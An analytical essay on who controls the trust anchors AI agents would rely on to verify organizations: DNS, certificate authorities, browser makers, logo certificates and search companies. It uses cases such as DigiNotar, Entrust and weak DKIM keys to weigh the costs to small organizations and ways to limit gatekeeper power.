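At 95% adoption, an agent could reasonably pause at every payment page without a signed statement. The companies and institutions that decide which signatures count would then also influence who gets paid. Northfield Water could lose payments from willing customers, even with a working payment page, because the developer of a popular agent didn't accept its certificate.

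This worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that checks an organization's statements needs a trust anchor.
2. Only a few bodies supply the anchors that agents accept.
3. Agents will avoid organizations that lack these bodies' approval.
4. These bodies therefore gain power over who can do business.

Agents need anchors because every chain of signatures has to end at a key the agent already accepts. An anchor doesn't have to be a large institution. For example, an agent that starts from a paper bill relies on the user's own mail. The type of check determines whether only a few bodies supply the other anchors, and whether agents will avoid anyone those bodies haven't approved.

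| Who decides | What they can withhold | Where a refused organization can go |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN, which coordinates the DNS | A whole domain ending, such as .ru | Nowhere with the same name |
| A registry, such as Verisign for .com | A domain and every name beneath it | A new name under another ending |
| A registrar, such as GoDaddy | Control of a domain's settings | Another registrar, if the old one releases the domain |
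| A certificate authority (CA) | A certificate | Another CA |
| A browser maker | Acceptance of a CA | The CA's customers can switch to another CA |
| A mark certificate issuer | A verified logo | Another issuer that mail services accept |
| C2PA | A CA's place on its trust list | Certificates that software won't mark as trusted |
| An agent's developer or a search company | Customers | Users of other agents and search engines |

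### The DNS root, registries and registrars

Every DNSSEC signature leads back to a single key at the DNS root. IANA, the part of ICANN that maintains the internet's central lists, publishes the key's details in *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* for the software that checks signatures. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff usually use the key four times a year, with representatives of the internet community taking part, to sign the working keys for a three-month period. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes a multi-year replacement of the root key that ICANN is carrying out with Verisign.

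Williams (2026) argues in *AI Trust & Governance With DNS*, a presentation for Infoblox, that control of the DNS root crosses borders. Twelve organizations run the root servers, including NASA, the University of Maryland and groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But nine of the 12 are American, and the 12 don't each decide how to answer queries, because they all serve copies of the same signed data.

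In 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings, and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN refused within days, and its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had no power to impose sanctions and that its role was to keep the internet working. Removing .ru would have cut off Russian hospitals and independent newspapers along with the government. But no technical barrier prevents ICANN from agreeing to such a request, so agents would depend on it continuing to refuse.

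Registries and registrars have less freedom to refuse, because courts and governments can give them orders. In February 2011, US authorities seized mooo.com while pursuing a site accused of distributing child abuse images. About 84,000 unrelated sites on the same domain displayed a notice linking them to the crime until the authorities corrected the mistake. The US also seized two domains belonging to Rojadirecta, a site with links to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found it lawful. The US returned them after about 19 months.

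A small business can lose its domains without a court case. In 2007 the American registrar eNom disabled about 80 domains belonging to Steve Marshall, a British travel agent in Spain who sold trips to Cuba and was on a US sanctions list. eNom didn't warn Marshall and refused to release the domains.

If an organization's domain were seized, its website and email would stop working. If the organization also relied on that domain to verify its phone numbers and software endpoints, agents would stop trusting those too, even a phone line that still worked.

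### CAs and the browser makers that admit them

CAs compete with one another. A few dozen can issue certificates that the major browsers accept, and the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, which charges nothing, serves more than half of all websites. If one CA turned Northfield Water down, the utility could probably get a certificate from another within minutes.

CAs need approval from browser makers. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of the CAs their software accepts. A CA missing from Google's list is of little use to a public website, because Chrome accounts for about two thirds of web browsing. Agents that connect without a browser often use software with a copy of Mozilla's list.

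Entrust, a long-established CA whose customers included banks and governments, lost this approval in 2024. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Apple and Mozilla made similar decisions. Certificates issued before the November deadlines kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to switch. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates and then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

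The Entrust case is evidence that browser makers control which CAs do business. It is much weaker evidence that they have the same control over ordinary organizations, because Entrust's customers could stay online. Google made the decision under its own policy, and Entrust could not appeal to any independent body except a court.

Competition between CAs also fails when they all face the same legal restriction. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, sanctions led Western CAs to stop serving many Russian customers, and Russia's government set up its own CA. The Russian company Yandex's browser accepted the new CA, but the main Western browsers didn't. An agent with the usual list of CAs would therefore refuse the genuine website of a Russian bank that used a certificate from the Russian CA.

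### The dispute over European certificates

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which come from issuers that national supervisors approve. This would give governments a say in which certificate issuers browsers trust. Supporters argued that visitors should be able to see who runs a website, and that a few mostly American companies shouldn't make the final decision about European issuers.

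Mozilla and more than 500 researchers objected in 2023 that browsers would have to accept any certificate authority (CA) a member state had approved, without adding security requirements of their own. An accepted CA can issue a certificate for any domain, so one that is careless or gives in to pressure could endanger people throughout the EU. Browser makers had used their veto against a government in 2019, when Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked a state certificate that Kazakhstan had told its citizens to install and that allowed the government to read encrypted traffic.

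The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the duty to recognize QWACs but left browser makers free to decide how to secure connections. A browser maker can still act against a QWAC if it has a substantiated security concern. It has to notify the authorities, and a national supervisor can ask it to stop acting against the certificate if an investigation leaves the certificate's status intact.

This gives a European issuer the kind of outside review that Entrust lacked. But it also leaves browser makers less free to act on their own judgment, which could matter if a supervisor is slow or under political pressure.

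### Logos, media and agent developers

Fewer companies control verified logos. The BIMI Group lists three issuers, and each mail service decides which issuers to accept. For signed media, C2PA decides which CAs go on its trust list, and its members include makers of the cameras and editing programs that need certificates.

An agent's developer decides which CAs, logos and directories the agent accepts, what it does when a statement is missing, and whether the user can change these settings. A search company has influence earlier because it chooses which websites the agent sees. Google handles around 90% of web searches worldwide.

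Google also has a role at most of the other control points. It makes Chrome, runs a CA, operates the registries for .app and .dev, decides which logos Gmail displays, belongs to C2PA and develops AI agents. Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025), which leaves out country-code endings such as .uk, found that Google's network hosted the DNS servers for 41.2% of signed domains and Cloudflare's hosted those for another 23.5%.

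An agent that used Google's search results, list of certificate authorities and business listings would rely on one company for all three checks.

### What approval costs a small organization

Agents will avoid unapproved organizations only if their developers require approval. For most marks of approval, such a requirement would make an agent useless today. DMARCguard found BIMI records on only 0.4% of 5.5 million domains, so an agent that required one would reject nearly every domain.

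The risk will grow if large organizations adopt a mark and developers start to treat its absence as suspicious. BIMI is already about 19 times as common among the 10,000 busiest domains, at 7.5%. DMARC is only about twice as common there, at 62.5% compared with 30.4%. A DMARC record takes only staff time to set up, while a verified logo in Gmail also requires a paid certificate. The fee probably explains part of the difference, although a small organization may also see less value in displaying a logo. Of the domains with a BIMI record, 28.2% had one that didn't lead to a valid logo.

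Northfield Water pays little more than $10 a year for its domain and can get its web certificate free. A Verified Mark Certificate costs at least $749 a year, and applying for the US trademark it relies on costs at least $350 for each class of goods or services. In countries that the World Bank classifies as low-income, the certificate alone would cost more than 60% of annual national income per person, which is below about $1,200.

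Paperwork requirements can exclude organizations that could afford the fee. A village water committee may have no registration number, trademark or listed phone number for a CA to check. A scammer with enough money to form a company and register a trademark could pass these checks more easily. A Common Mark Certificate avoids the trademark requirement, but Gmail doesn't give its holders a checkmark.

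Government requirements can raise adoption without relying on a gatekeeper's fees. After the US government required its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC, DMARCguard found DMARC records on 76.4% of .gov domains, well above the overall rate. Small charities would probably need technical help as well as a rule.

### The domain industry's case for the DNS

Companies that sell or run domain names argue that the DNS protects organizations from gatekeepers. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, warns in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that proprietary systems would divide agents into silos, where one company's agents would work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. Williams argues that an organization can add agents and business partners under its own domain without a registry's approval, whereas a commercial registry of agents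 could set opaque rules or sell the best positions.

If an agent can't use Northfield Water's own DNS records, it will probably rely on a search engine or a directory, which gives more power to a company the utility doesn't control. This is a good argument against replacing the DNS with a platform's directory.

Critics point out that the domain industry would profit from the proposals. CircleID published Alan Wallace's analysis of ANS and DNSid under a headline with the claim that the industry "would like to sell" agents their names. Domain Brief also finds it striking that so many of the proposals come from this industry. Identity Digital, the company behind DNSid, says it operates more than 34 million domains. Elliot Noss, the former head of the registrar Tucows, is behind Groundmark.

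None of these proposals requires a new domain for each agent, so Northfield Water could name a thousand agents under the domain it already has. The industry would benefit indirectly, because the more checks depend on a domain, the harder it is for the holder to give it up when the price rises. Verisign's contract lets it raise the wholesale price of .com by up to 7% in four of every six years, or about 31% over the six years. The companies that register agents for ANS and run its logs may also charge for their services.

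Sine also claims that businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but the April specification leaves this check to future work. In Sine's example, a supplier buys the agent that a customer uses to compare suppliers, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. If the new owner didn't register the change, the customer could check the agent's ANS record and find nothing wrong.

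### A compromised certificate authority

Dividing control among many CAs creates its own weakness, because an intruder who breaks into any one of them can impersonate any website.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't alert the public or the browser makers. The false Google certificate became public in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a list of the CAs Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

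An agent making the standard checks would have accepted the false certificate, because DigiNotar's signature on it was genuine. Removing DigiNotar from browsers stopped the attack but caused problems for legitimate sites. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for public services, and an agent with the updated list of trusted authorities would have rejected any government site still waiting for a new certificate. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands so that officials could replace their certificates.

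### Weakened cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics behind signatures would be harder to contain, because removing one company wouldn't fix it. HTTPS, DNSSEC, DKIM, mark certificates, Content Credentials and most signed lists rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. An agent that combined all these checks would have little protection if both methods failed.

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the end of June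 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common key size for websites.

US agencies had described the danger in different terms three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A developer can't tell from any of these statements which signatures an agent should stop accepting.

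The Rupture Brief adds that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two AI companies and the officials they consult. Both companies also develop agents, so they may know which checks are unsafe before their competitors do. Secrecy gives defenders time to prepare, but everyone else must meanwhile rely on the companies' judgment.

Short RSA keys are already publicly known to be weak. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, the kind of calculation that would reveal a private key of that size. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) described two further advances that affect 1,024-bit keys. Both reports describe 2,048-bit RSA as still secure.

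Many organizations still sign email with 1,024-bit keys. Strotmann's *Emails* describes a mid-2024 check of the million most popular domains that found DKIM keys on about 475,000 of them. Almost half of the keys were 1,024 bits or shorter. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* counts only 1,726 below 1,024 bits, so nearly all of that half were exactly 1,024. *Most DKIM keys seen in 2021 were 2k RSA* (2022) found about twice as many 2,048-bit keys as 1,024-bit keys, but it used a different sample, so the two results don't show that keys have become shorter.

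In *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, robin (2026) found 2,508 DKIM keys below 1,024 bits among the top million domains in December. Separately, 96 domains were using keys affected by a software fault that became public in 2008, so anyone can forge validly signed email from them. An agent should reject DKIM signatures made with keys below 1,024 bits. If the key is exactly 1,024 bits, the agent should confirm a payment request by another route.

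Short keys have also been common in DNSSEC. APNIC's *DNSSEC algorithms for TLDs (and everyone else)* (2022) found 1,024-bit RSA keys in 47% of signed domains. The operators of 765 domain endings, about half of those it lists, signed their records with keys of this size. A weak key for a domain ending can expose every domain under it, including those with strong keys of their own.

Whisper's more recent figures give the type of key but not its length. In December 2025, 58% of the 9.9 million signed domains in its sample used RSA. APNIC had found that about 92% of the RSA keys that sign DNS records were 1,024 bits. If that was still true, about 5.3 million of Whisper's domains had a 1,024-bit key. The real number may be lower, since operators had more than three years to replace these keys. Viktor, in *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys*, also notes that hosting providers sometimes use the same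 key for several customers' domains.

Moving the DNS to post-quantum signatures will be hard. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* identifies signature size as the main obstacle. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, almost twice the 1,232-byte maximum that DNS operators aim for in a whole reply.

Even a smaller change to the root's keys has caused disagreement. ICANN (2026) summarizes responses to a plan to change the root's signature method, which would temporarily shorten one of its RSA keys to 1,536 bits. Several respondents objected that the shorter key would weaken the root's security for about three years. Verisign supported the choice with measurements suggesting that only 1% to 5% of replies would exceed the size limit. Everyone who uses DNSSEC would bear the risk, including those who did not take part in the consultation.

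### Transparency logs

After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers designed the public logs in which CAs now record their certificates. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018. If a CA issued a false certificate for northfieldwater.example, Chrome would reject it unless it was in a log, where the utility could find it.

The utility would have to watch the logs, however. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian CA that Microsoft's software accepted, issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs the service there. The certificates were in public logs but drew attention only in September 2025, even though Cloudflare offers customers a log-monitoring service. A small utility would probably have to pay someone to watch the logs. An agent may also pay an impostor before anyone notices a false entry. Logs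 also reveal the names of websites that an organization might prefer to keep private.

### Requiring several anchors to agree

An agent could limit any one institution's power by consulting several. Suppose it asks three independent sources, such as a regulator, a business register and a certificate authority, whether a domain belongs to an organization. Each has a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for an impostor. A large organization has a 10% chance of being missing from each source, and a small one 50%.

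| Rule | Impostors accepted | Large organizations refused | Small organizations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source is enough | 5.9% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| At least two must agree | 0.12% | 2.8% | 50% |
| All three must agree | 0.0008% | 27.1% | 87.5% |

Under these assumed percentages, requiring two sources stops nearly all impostors and hardly affects large organizations, but half of the small ones fail verification. It would be fairer to let a small organization substitute other evidence, such as a paper bill or a call to a known number. The benefit of a second source disappears if the sources copy from one another or depend on the same weakened signatures.

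### User-chosen anchors and open registries

Users could choose their own anchors. In 2011 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, a browser add-on that let people decide which servers would vouch for a website's certificate. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, declined to build it into Chrome. He argued that almost nobody would change the defaults, so the browser maker would still be choosing for nearly everyone.

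An agent could make this easier by managing a list of trusted sources that a consumer group or the user's bank maintains. The user would still have to choose whom to trust, and a scammer could persuade them to add a bad source. Developers could let users add sources freely but require a delay before an agent makes a large payment based on a new one.

Public registers could also record official domains and offer the data free to every developer. If Ohio's utility regulator published a current list of water companies' websites, an agent could match Northfield Water to its domain without a paid certificate or a search company's approval. The regulator would need staff to verify changes quickly, and poorer countries might need outside funding. A government could leave out a charity or newspaper it disliked, so an agent shouldn't treat such a list as the only evidence.

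### Rights of appeal

Domain disputes already have a kind of appeal process, the UDRP, which Williams praises. It lets trademark owners take over a domain that someone registered in bad faith. A case at the World Intellectual Property Organization costs at least $1,500 and usually takes about two months, which is too slow to stop most scams. The procedure also wouldn't help an organization that an agent had wrongly refused.

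An organization may not know that an agent has refused to use its site. If an agent tells a customer that it couldn't confirm Northfield Water's payment page, the utility sees only a missing payment. Developers could publish the reasons their agents refuse sites and let organizations request a review. They would need people to handle these requests, many of which would come from scammers. Detailed reasons would also help scammers adjust their sites, but a developer could limit this risk by giving full explanations only to organizations that prove their identity through a regulator or an established phone number.

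The review would also have to be fast. Rojadirecta waited about 19 months to get its domains back, but a utility that bills monthly could lose a round of payments in a few weeks.
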